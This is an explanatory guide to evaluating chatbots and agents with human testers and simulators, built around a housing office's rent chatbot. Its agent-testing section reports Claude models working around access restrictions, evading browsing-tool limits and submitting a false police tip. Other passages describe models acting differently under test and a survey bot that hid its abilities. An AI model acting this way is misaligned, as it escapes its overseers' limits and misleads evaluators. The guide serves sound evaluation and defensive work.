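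Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, close to the five minutes the researchers required. Individual averages ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes, so the rule didn't determine everyone's use, but it probably influenced the overall average more than people's interest in ChatGPT did. Evaluators who want to know how much people will use a product shouldn't set a minimum.

### The screen, the clock and the payment

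The housing office runs its test on a copy of the public web page, with the same model, hidden instructions, introduction and language menu. A plain test page would be easier to build but could hide faults, such as a menu that nobody can find. The public page has no login, so the chatbot keeps no memory between visits, and neither does the test version. If the office later adds accounts, it will have to test return visits separately.

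Participants use their own phone or computer where they can, and the office records which device they use. A deadline at the end of a long reply is easy to see on a laptop but may be three swipes down on a phone. This problem doesn't show up on the tablets that the office lends in libraries, so the office also asks some library participants to use a phone.

Results from typed conversations may not apply to spoken ones. In the four-week trial, people disclosed more about themselves in text than in either voice mode, perhaps because typing is more private in public places. A tenant may not want to discuss debt aloud on a bus, for example. The rent chatbot has no voice mode, but if the city puts it on the phone line, the office should repeat the test by voice.

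Participants in the office can open other websites and are asked afterwards what they used. Barring other sources would isolate the chatbot's contribution, but it would invalidate the measure of over-reliance, which depends on whether people check answers when they can.

A control group shows whether the chatbot helps at all. The office recruits another 400 people, 100 from each of its four groups, gives them the same cases and lets them use the current web page and anything else online. It doesn't let them call the phone line, because hundreds of invented calls would keep real tenants waiting. Paying them £3 each adds £1,200. With 1,600 people using the chatbot, a control group of 400 is enough to detect an overall difference in success rates of about 7 percentage points. If 80% of people succeed with the chatbot and 79% without it, the chatbot has met the pass mark, but the test hasn't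 shown that it improves on the web page.

Participants should be paid enough to take their time, but the payment scheme shouldn't change how they behave. A bonus per message would encourage them to send unnecessary messages, and a minimum time would encourage idle chat. A flat £3 rewards people who finish quickly, so the office pays extra to anyone who needs more than 20 minutes. This removes the penalty for being slow, but people may still be tempted to rush. A bonus for choosing the correct step would give them a reason to try harder, though it might make them more careful than real tenants. The office tests this bonus in a pilot with 200 people, offering £1 to a randomly chosen half. If the bonus raises the success rate sharply, lack of effort is probably lowering the results of the main test.

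### Spreading people evenly over topics and groups

Testers who decide for themselves what to try tend to choose the same few subjects. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy that Google DeepMind developed for red teaming. Software fills in a template with random values, so each tester receives a different combination of instructions. These specify which rule to try to make the model break, how aggressively to push, what kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech or stereotypes, which demographic group to target. The tester picks the topic and writes the messages.

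In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations this way. The attacks were spread fairly evenly over the demographic groups, except three groups for which Weidinger and colleagues couldn't recruit enough people. The researchers paid participants by time spent, so that nobody gained by rushing.

Random combinations of demographic traits also let the researchers look for effects that separate tests would miss. The model was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender, but it was more likely to do so about some combinations, including some groups of women of colour. Judgments differed between annotators. Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other annotators.

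The method has a practical limit, because testers can keep only so many instructions in mind, and *STAR* stopped at five.

STAR's testers were trying to cause harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) also includes innocent requests that carry a high risk of accidental harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. The rent chatbot's main risks come from such requests, so the office spreads ordinary cases, rather than attacks, across its groups. It sets the number of cases for each group to match last year's calls.

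| Type of case | Sessions in each group | Sessions in all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| A document is missing | 150 | 600 |
| The tenant wants to know who can get the grant | 100 | 400 |
| The office has refused the application | 75 | 300 |
| The landlord has sent an eviction notice | 75 | 300 |
| Total | 400 | 1,600 |

Within each group, software assigns the cases at random. Otherwise, newcomers to chatbots might do badly just because more of them got eviction notices. The office can compare whole groups, but it should be cautious about a single cell, because with 75 sessions and a 70% success rate, the margin of error is about 10 points either way.

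### Comparing the tasks with actual use

An even spread can still be unrealistic. Weidinger and colleagues grouped STAR's conversations by subject, along with real conversations that users had flagged for undesirable model behavior. The shares below come from their counts.

| Subject | Real flagged conversations | STAR conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 1% |
| Software and image analysis | 13% | 0% |
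| Racism and gender or race bias | 4% | 42% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 14% |

Most of this gap was deliberate, since the instructions told testers to look for bias. But some of it came from the setting. For example, testers couldn't upload documents, so the study could not reveal failures that begin with an uploaded file.

Evaluators of general assistants can compare their tasks with published data on ordinary use. As of December 2026, the newest such dataset for ChatGPT is OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, which draws on messages from July 2024 to September 2026. OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use, because it covers only accounts that individuals manage and leaves out the coding tool Codex. It would therefore be a poor basis for judging whether an office assistant's test tasks are realistic.

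Recent usage data matter because habits change. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), the share of work messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, so a task list based on mid-2024 data would probably include too many work tasks. The mix of users also changes. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* tracks the share of messages from people aged 35 and over in 111 countries.

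To compare their test messages with the published data, evaluators sort a random sample of them into the same categories. OpenAI uses "asking" for requests for information, "doing" for requests to produce something or perform a task, and "expressing" for messages that share views or feelings without a request. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of an earlier study, gives a split of 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. An evaluator today should download the September 2026 shares. The example here uses the older shares to show the arithmetic, and its test results are invented.

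| Kind of message | Share in the test | Share in actual use | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 70% | 49% | 90% |
| Doing | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Expressing | 5% | 11% | 70% |

The model's success rate is 81.5% when categories are weighted by their share of the test, but 75.8% when they are weighted by their share of actual use, because the test had too many of the requests that the model handles best. This reweighting assumes that the messages within each category resemble real ones, and it can't account for categories that the test left out, such as software in STAR.

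Sometimes a test should differ from ordinary use. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that only 1.9% of conversations in OpenAI's research concerned relationships, feelings or personal reflection, while the four-week trial gave a third of its participants a personal topic every day. This was sensible because a study of emotional dependence would otherwise have had very few such conversations to examine, but an average over all the trial's participants would not describe ChatGPT's users.

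ChatGPT data are of little use for the rent chatbot, because nearly all its visitors will want help with rent. Call records are a closer match, but people may phone about harder problems than they would type into a website. So the office also checks its cases against the search terms visitors enter on the current web page.

### Testing agents without harming outsiders

A chatbot that only replies can mislead the participant, who has agreed to take part, but an agent, a model that can act on websites or in other software, can also affect people who don't know about the test. If the housing office adds a feature that submits forms and emails landlords, the agent could email a real landlord about an invented tenant's debts during one careless session.

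Unintended actions by models have already affected real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of incident involving its Claude models. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

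On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a made-up sighting through a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam, so detectives never received it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The model's instructions had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but they "did not rule out form submissions".

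Listing every harmful action in advance is hard, and on the live web any omission can affect someone. In a closed copy, the same tip would have gone to a fictional police force. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

A copy is safe only if it is actually closed off from real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. An outside evaluator's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told it was not. Anthropic thinks this may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. In one case, the invented target also shared its name with a real website.

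Anthropic now asks outside security evaluators to block internet access by default and check the block before every evaluation. Evaluators should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. They should also have a monitor that can stop a run, and confirm that each task is possible, because agents that get stuck often look for a workaround. These rules are for security tests with reduced safeguards, but most of them also suit ordinary agents.

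The housing office builds a copy of its application system, fills it with invented tenants and sends all outgoing email to a mailbox that only its staff can open. Before each day's sessions, someone tries to reach an outside website from inside the copy to check that it is isolated. Participants may ask for things that the designers didn't expect, so the copy also needs a pretend landlord, bank and advice centre. Without these, the agent will get stuck where real tenants would not.

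An artificial world may also change how the agent behaves. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct or an incorrect purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. So a model that guesses the wrong purpose may look less safe than it is. The office should make its copy look like a working service, with ordinary records and no obvious traps. It should also read the agent's reasoning, where available, for mistaken guesses about what the test is for.

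## Checking that participants are real and treating them fairly

The housing office now has cases and participants. Before it trusts the results, it has to check that each session came from a real person in the right group who was trying to do the task. Four kinds of participant can mislead it, each affecting the results differently.

| Problem | What happens in the rent test | Likely effect on the result |
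|---|---|---|
| Automated respondent | A program opens the link, chats with the assistant and picks a next step | A capable program raises the success rate; a crude script lowers it |
| Model-written text | A person gives the case to another chatbot and pastes its message into the test | Raises the success rate and hides what people find hard to explain |
| False profile | A regular chatbot user claims never to have used one | Makes one group's results look like another's |
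| Inattention | A person skims the letter and clicks any answer | Lowers the success rate and shrinks real differences |

Inattentive participants can make a good chatbot fail the test. Suppose the list of next steps has five options and one participant in ten picks at random. If 80% of the others succeed, the measured success rate is 74%, well below the office's pass mark. But real tenants also skim letters, so the office should remove participants who ignored the task but keep those who were only careless.

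False profiles distort results most in small groups. The office calculated earlier that it might have to screen 8,000 panel members to find 400 who had never used a chatbot. If just 2% of the other 7,600 guess that the study wants newcomers and claim to be new, those 152 people would make up 28% of the apparent newcomers. Suppose real newcomers succeed 66% of the time and experienced users 85%. The combined group would then score 71% and pass the 70% minimum for newcomers, although the real newcomers fell short of it. This is another reason to look for newcomers in libraries, where staff meet them in person.

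### The dispute over automated respondents

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that answers surveys by itself. It gives OpenAI's o4-mini model an invented person's age, education, income and home state, about 500 words of general instructions, and a memory of its earlier answers. Westwood tested the program 300 times on each of 20 attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer that researchers use to catch people who aren't reading. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also hid its abilities by declining 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. Westwood estimates the cost at about five cents a survey, compared with a typical payment of $1.50.

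To save time, Westwood gave the questions directly to the model instead of running the program through a survey website. The 99.8% result therefore shows that attention checks no longer separate people from models, but not whether a panel company would have noticed the account.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) mainly object that showing an agent can complete a survey is not evidence that agents are contaminating real survey data. They argue that an agent that can finish a survey from a link would still have to build up a credible account on a panel that tracks identities, devices and behaviour across many studies. They also object that Westwood withheld the code. In the manuscript, Westwood reports withholding only the scripts that submit answers automatically, to prevent misuse.

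One of the reply's five authors, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and another, David Rothschild, formerly advised it. PNAS, the journal that published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026. Neither fact shows which side is right. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Westwood does not contend that synthetic respondents dominate panels. They differ mainly over how worried researchers should be while the number of agents in panels is unknown.

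In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and other researchers tried to count the AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Their detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs, and at most 1% on each of the other platforms. The flagged respondents mostly gave poor answers, which suggests they were old-fashioned scripts rather than language models. The study also found that differences in quality between human participants on different kinds of platform mattered several times more than agents or AI-assisted answers.

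Prolific paid for this study and built the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector had earlier caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test it. The validation sample is also small. By the rule of three, no errors in about 125 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 2.4%, which is more than the share of agents the study found on most platforms.

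*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher rates. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its detection tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Careless people may also fail such tests, so the rates probably include more than agents. Even so, the lowest platform rate is several times what Gordon's team found on most platforms. Both studies found that platforms differ greatly, so an evaluator can't safely assume that one platform's rate applies to another.

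### How often people get help from a model

People who consult a chatbot while doing the task themselves are harder to detect, because a real person with a real account is present throughout. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for them in a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere, anyone who pasted something into every open question, and anyone who admitted using AI.

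The checks flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%). With so few participants, the true rate on Prolific could plausibly be from about 3% to 19%. Nobody knows how many of the flags were right. Someone who writes answers in a word processor could be flagged, while someone who photographs the screen and uses AI for a single answer would not be flagged. About 41% of participants on Mechanical Turk also came from closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

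Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed the behaviour more directly. They asked people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to upload their Prolific records too, and matched the two by time. The matched data cover 712,930 submissions by 408 people between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the response to a task, based on the messages that overlapped with it. The model's classifications matched a human reader's in 88 of 100 sampled overlapping tasks.

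Workers had used ChatGPT for 7,100 submissions, or 1.00%, and the rate did not rise detectably over the period. About 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but 21 of them, the top 5%, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, almost exactly the same rate as for unassisted ones. In 60 cases the instructions clearly prohibited AI, and the researchers approved and paid for all of them.

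The true rate could be higher, because about three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services whose records Sehgal and colleagues didn't have. The rate among all Prolific members could be lower, though, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

The 1% and the 8% measure different things. Sehgal and colleagues counted submissions to every kind of study, including many that probably needed only a few clicks, while Xu and Malkin counted people who had to answer several questions in writing. A chatbot test is more like Xu and Malkin's task. Sehgal and colleagues also found that help was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and a 20-minute conversation for £3 is fairly long for a panel task. The office should therefore plan for more than 1%.

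Researchers' impressions are a poor guide to how often crowdworkers submit model-written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of these 100, 44 had seen what they took to be model-written answers. That figure doesn't measure what share of answers were model-written, and researchers who worry about the problem were probably more likely to reply. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed such answers, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed them.

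### What contamination does to a score

If evaluators know the share of model-written sessions, c, they can calculate the effect on a success rate:

measured rate = (1 − c) × real users' rate + c × model-written rate

Suppose that real users succeed 50% of the time and model-written sessions succeed 90% of the time.

| Share of model-written sessions | Measured success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% |
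| 1% | 50.4% |
| 8% | 53.2% |
| 83.7% | 83.5% |

At 1% contamination, the error is too small to matter. At 8%, it is 3.2 points, more than the margin of error for 1,600 people (about 2.5 points). Recruiting more people reduces the margin of error but not the contamination. At 83.7%, the test mostly measures how well one model talks to another, and a chatbot that fails half its users appears to pass the office's overall mark.

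The 90% is an assumption, but the direction is plausible because simulated patients in the Oxford experiment did better than human participants. In other studies, contamination can have the opposite effect. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which 10% assistance shrank the effect of an experimental treatment from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which 4.4% assistance inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points.

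Contamination also creates false differences between groups. If 15% of the regular chatbot users have a model write their messages and none of the newcomers do, the regular users will seem 6 points better in this example even if the two groups are equally able.

### Why model-written messages do special harm here

When participants submit model-written text, it does more damage in a chatbot test than in an opinion survey, where it spoils one answer. A participant's message to a chatbot is part of what the evaluators are studying, and it affects every later reply.

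In the bakery worker's case, if a participant writes only "they turned me down", the chatbot has to ask which letter arrived. A participant who gives the letter to another model first might instead paste in a neat paragraph with the date of the letter, the income limit and the extra shifts in February. The chatbot then has everything it needs and gives the right answer. The office would conclude that its chatbot handles refusals well, even though the chatbot never had to deal with the vague message that the case was meant to produce.

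Xu and Malkin's data suggest how large the change might be. When they asked how drone operators should handle people's data, flagged participants' answers had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for everyone else. Flagged answers were also more alike. Model-written messages would therefore make the users in a test seem more thorough and less varied than they are, which matters because the office recruited four different groups to see how they vary.

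Developers may also read the transcripts later to decide what to fix. If the supposed users always supplied the date, developers may leave out a question about dates.

### Safeguards, from recruitment to analysis

Each of the following checks catches something that the others miss, and almost all of them can exclude people the office needs.

| Check, in order of use | What it catches | Whom it may wrongly exclude |
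|---|---|---|
| Ask the panel how it verifies identity and limits how often members take part | Duplicate accounts, false locations, some agents | People without identity documents, or unwilling to upload them |
| Hide which screening answer qualifies, and ask again later in different words | False profiles | People who misread the question once |
| Ask people to write their own messages | Nothing directly, but it deters some people and agents | People who need a translator, if the request is too broad |
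| Record when people paste text | Pasted messages and some agents | People who translate, dictate or draft elsewhere |
| Hide an instruction or tick box in the page's code | Some agents | People who use screen readers |
| Ask easy questions about the case | Inattentive people | People who read English slowly or with difficulty |
| Read the messages | Model-written text and nonsense | People who write formally, including many second-language writers |

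Identity checks come first because they remove some problems before anyone gets paid. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, describes "bank-grade ID verification" and automatic checks for AI agents since February 2026. CloudResearch, another panel company, matches members' selfies to government documents. These are the companies' own accounts. Westwood suggests asking any panel how often it repeats its identity checks, how many surveys a member has recently completed, and whether anyone has reported the member for using AI. A verified member can still use a program to answer the survey, and collecting identity documents creates a privacy risk.

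A stricter check doesn't always produce better data. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* compared three ways to filter the same 11,114 people from an online marketplace in 2024. Trap questions would have removed 18% of them, a commercial screening system 48%, and a requirement to match an official list of voters 64%. Yet trap questions nearly eliminated yea-saying, the habit of agreeing with everything, while matching to the voter list made it worse. A voter list would be a particularly bad filter for the rent test, because many tenants with limited English may not be able to vote.

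Asking participants not to use AI takes almost no effort. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, the share of participants flagged for AI use fell from 8% to 0%, although with 50 people in each version this could be chance. In separate trials in February 2026, they told three commercial agents to fill in the same survey. Claude and Gemini refused every time, and Perplexity finished 7 of 30 attempts. Asking people afterwards whether they had used AI was less effective. None of the 150 Prolific participants admitted it, even though they had been promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay.

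Tenants at home use translators and look things up, so the office can't simply ban AI. It asks participants to write their own messages but lets them translate and search, and asks them to report what they used. It also lets them paste text. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and some appeared to have switched off the survey's recording software.

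A single check is not enough to catch AI agents. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) sent nine agents through a survey 40 times each. One hidden instruction caught five of the agents every time and never caught the other four. Paste records caught two of those four every time. A tick box that people can't see caught between 3% and 100% of attempts, depending on the agent. Three agents ran on a home computer for the price of electricity, so cost may not deter people for long.

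The written answers separated all nine agents from 3,242 human participants by a wide margin, which is a good reason to read the messages. A screen reader may read hidden text aloud, so the office turns off hidden-text traps for the 15 people it recruited because they use screen readers.

Software that detects AI writing can help with long texts but is risky for short ones. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays from before ChatGPT existed. The detectors rarely labelled an essay as written by AI, but one detector's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less certain verdicts. A person who drafts in Polish and translates the result produces this kind of mixed text, and a message to a chatbot is far shorter than an essay. Westwood also warns that harder tests may filter out people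 with less education and people who aren't native speakers.

Speed is another weak sign of AI use. Of the researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, 64% relied on unusually fast completion. But the participants Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish early. Unusual reaction times are also inconclusive. They had led the *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* team to suggest that bots might be in its Prolific data, but the team now accepts that these patterns don't establish that.

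Upper time limits are worse for a test like the office's. *Just Be Human* (2026), a study with 1,000 participants, excluded 86 people, half of them for taking longer than 15 minutes and only one for being too fast. The 15-minute limit may have suited a short survey, but in the rent test it would mainly remove slow readers, newcomers and people who check a dictionary.

### Deciding whom to exclude

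When problems are rare, even a good check can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 1% of the office's 1,600 participants are agents, and a check catches all 16 but also flags 2.4% of real people. It would flag 38 real people, so about 70% of the participants it flagged would be innocent.

The office excludes a session only if two unrelated signs suggest that the participant isn't genuine and a staff member who has read the transcript, but has not seen the outcome, finds no innocent explanation. A pasted message in polished English is one sign. If the participant also explains the next step in fluent English, translation is a less likely explanation for the pasted message, but the office still needs a different kind of sign, such as a failed question about the case or a reply that follows a hidden instruction.

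The office writes this rule down before the test and reports exclusions for each group. If the check removes 12% of people with limited English and 2% of fluent speakers, it is probably catching translation rather than cheating. The office also reports the success rate with and without the suspect sessions, as Velutharambath and colleagues recommend. A chatbot that scores 82% with them and 79% without them has passed only if those sessions were genuine, so the office decides beforehand to use the lower figure.

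### Consent and the privacy of transcripts

These checks record more about participants, who should be told so before they agree to take part. Xu and Malkin told participants that they would record internet addresses, everything typed, clicks and mouse movements. Sehgal and colleagues did not tell people in the invitation that they had been chosen because they had once donated their ChatGPT histories, and disclosed in the consent form only that a coded identifier might connect their responses "to prior research records". A university ethics board approved this, and franker wording might have put off the people the study needed to observe. But a participant could easily have agreed without realising that researchers would compare their private chats with their paid work.

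The rent test doesn't need that kind of secrecy. Its consent form explains, in the participant's own language, that the office saves the conversation, notes when someone pastes text and automatically checks for software. The office doesn't store text that people delete before sending, since someone who types a sentence about a violent partner and then deletes it has decided not to share it.

People also reveal real details while acting out an invented case, which may remind them of their own landlord or debts. The office asks participants to use only the names in the case, and software masks phone numbers and addresses before annotators see a transcript. The office stores answers about age and language in a separate file and sets a date for deleting the transcripts, and its contract bars the model's supplier from training on them. Even with names masked, a quotation labelled with a person's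 age and disability could identify them to a neighbour, because only 15 people took part in the screen-reader sessions.

### Pay when the evidence is uncertain

In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 39% of the researchers who had noticed AI use rejected the suspect work, and 16% withheld payment. A rejection can cost a worker more than the fee for that task, because many studies, including Xu and Malkin's, admit only people with an approval rate above 98%. Someone with 50 submissions and a single rejection has a rate of exactly 98% and no longer qualifies.

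Xu and Malkin paid everyone, whatever they suspected, and the office does the same because its signals are too unreliable to justify withholding pay. The drawback is weaker deterrence. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers almost always pay for assisted work, which suggests that workers have little to fear from using AI. They recommend combining signs from many studies to identify the few people responsible for most of it. In their data, removing the top 5% would have cut the rate from 1.00% to 0.40%. A panel can do this much more fairly than one office with one transcript, so the office reports strong cases to the panel and still pays the participant.

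The office also pays in full anyone who stops because a case upsets them. Otherwise, the people most distressed by the test would have a financial reason to continue.

### Harmful replies and support afterwards

The most likely harm from a rent chatbot is that a participant believes its bad advice. Someone who plays a refused tenant and is told that there is no hurry may remember this when a real letter arrives a year later. The office therefore ends every session by showing participants the correct next step and the reason for it, whether or not they got it right. This explanation has to come after the last question because it would otherwise change their answers.

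Some participants will have been evicted. Before assigning a case, the office asks people whether they would rather not receive one about eviction, and gives anyone who opts out a different kind of case. It records how many people opt out, because the eviction results will then leave out some of the people who know most about eviction. Every participant also receives the phone number of an advice service that has no connection with the test.

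A few participants may reveal a real emergency, such as an eviction the next morning, and help would come too late if nobody read the transcripts until the analysis. During the test, software flags messages that mention violence, self-harm or an imminent eviction, and an adviser reads them the same day. The panel hides participants' names, so the office arranges in advance to contact people through the panel's message system.

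In other tests, red teamers may spend hours getting a model to produce hateful text, which annotators then have to read. Both groups need to know the subject before they accept the work, be free to refuse particular topics without losing later jobs, and have paid breaks and access to counselling. Longer trials also need a plan for participants who get worse during the study. In a trial like the 28-day study of ChatGPT, weekly questions about loneliness and dependence let researchers spot this early. Before the trial starts, researchers should decide which scores will prompt a call, who will make it, and when to advise someone to stop.

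## Using language models in place of human testers

Recruiting participants, checking that they are genuine and looking after them takes up much of the housing office's time and budget. A user simulator, in which a language model plays the user, avoids this work, and the office could run a thousand simulated tenants overnight. The results would be useful only if the chatbot succeeded and failed in roughly the same places with simulated tenants as with people. In 2026 two groups of researchers checked this by giving people and simulators the same tasks.

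### How a simulator works

The simulator starts from instructions that the chatbot can't see. In the bakery worker's case, these would include the tenant's goal (find out what to do about the letter), the facts the tenant knows, and a persona, such as someone who writes short messages and has never challenged an official decision. They would also include a stopping rule, such as ending the conversation once the tenant knows what to do or has lost patience.

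The simulator writes the first message, and the office's software passes it to the chatbot. The software adds the chatbot's reply to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the simulator, which writes the next message. This continues until the simulator produces an agreed stop signal or the conversation reaches a limit, which was 30 user messages in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). The simulator then picks a next step from the same list that human participants see, so the office can score both against the same answer key.

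A realistic rule for when a simulated user should quit is hard to write. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes ConvApparel, a Google study of conversations about buying clothes. The study's simulator had instructions to quit if "overly annoyed", but it still did not behave like the human shoppers.

Simulators are most attractive while developers are still changing a chatbot every day. Paying 1,600 people costs £4,800 per test, while simulated sessions need only computing time and can all run at once. The office can also test yesterday's version and today's with the same simulated tenant, whereas a person who has already solved a case would bring that knowledge to the second test. Because a language model's messages vary from run to run, the office would still have to run each case several times.

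Simulation also protects people from having to relive an eviction or risk remembering a wrong deadline, although someone may still have to read the transcripts. This protection may be the best reason to begin with a simulator in tests about self-harm or abuse.

### Comparing 31 simulators with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison so far between language models and people as testers. It uses τ-bench (tau-bench), a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes orders or rebooks flights while following company policy. A language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific to play the role in 165 tasks, with an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, producing 495 conversations.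 Then 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

The researchers compared the customers' messages on four dimensions of behaviour.

| Dimension | What the researchers counted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D1) | Length, politeness, repetition and variety | 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's |
| Information pattern (D2) | How much customers reveal, and how early | In 50 of the tasks, people put 32% of their words in the first two messages and GPT-5-mini put 43% there |
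| Clarification (D3) | Signs of doubt or certainty, questions and objections | People expressed doubt in 7.3% of messages and GPT-4o in 14.6% |
| Error reaction (D4) | Frustration, accusations and changes of approach | People changed approach in 8.4% of messages and GPT-4o in 19.1% |

For each feature, they calculated a Dice score, which measures how close two numbers are:

Dice = 100 × 2 × (the smaller number) ÷ (the sum of both numbers)

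A feature scores 100 if GPT-4o and people show it at equal rates. GPT-4o expressed doubt twice as often as people, so that feature scores 100 × 2 × 7.3 ÷ 21.9, or about 67. Its rate of very short messages scores only about 7. A dimension's score is the average of its feature scores. The fourth dimension is a weaker measure than its name suggests, because the researchers counted frustration and accusations in all messages, not just those that followed a mistake by the agent.

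Two further measures concern results. The calibration error shows whether the agent succeeds as often with simulated customers as with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bands according to the agent's average success with all the simulators, then calculated:

calibration error = the sum, over all bands, of (share of tasks in the band) × (difference between the two success rates, ignoring its sign)

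The other measure compares ratings. People and models filled in the same questionnaire about the agent, and the researchers expressed the average difference between their answers as a fraction of the scale. Subtracting this from 1 and multiplying by 100 gives a score for agreement. The combined User-Sim Index is the average of all six parts:

index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + rating agreement) ÷ 6

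The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When the researchers compared the batches of people with one another, the score was 92.7.

| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 and people | People and other people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Error reaction | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Calibration, 100 × (1 − error) | 88.1 | 91.9 |
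| Rating agreement | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Combined index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

The gap is by far the widest in style and is small in calibration. An evaluator who wants a success rate may therefore choose a different simulator than an evaluator who wants to study how people write. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a calibration error of 0.086, almost as low as the 0.081 between batches of people, but its index was only 61.9. The housing office's primary measure is a success rate, so the office should look at the calibration error before the index.

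### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, and the highest rate was 77.8%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode".

Their transcripts suggest how it arises. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human customer typed just a name and five digits. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the same details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three messages, while the person took eight. In another task, the agent had found the wrong booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else for the agent to do.

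A simulated bakery worker would probably make the rent chatbot's task easier, just as a participant who pastes in model-written messages does. The simulated patients at Oxford similarly did better than people.

Simulators also rate agents differently from people. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.1's answers about using the agent again were 0.83 points higher than people's, but it was slightly less likely than people to judge that the agent had completed the task. Its bias is therefore inconsistent. The office should not have simulators fill in the participants' questionnaire.

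More recent models may make the agent's task even easier when they play the customer. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer, compared with 63.6% with people. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues recorded the same 63.6% for an agent running on GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap may come from comparing two different agents.

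### Stronger models are not reliably better simulators

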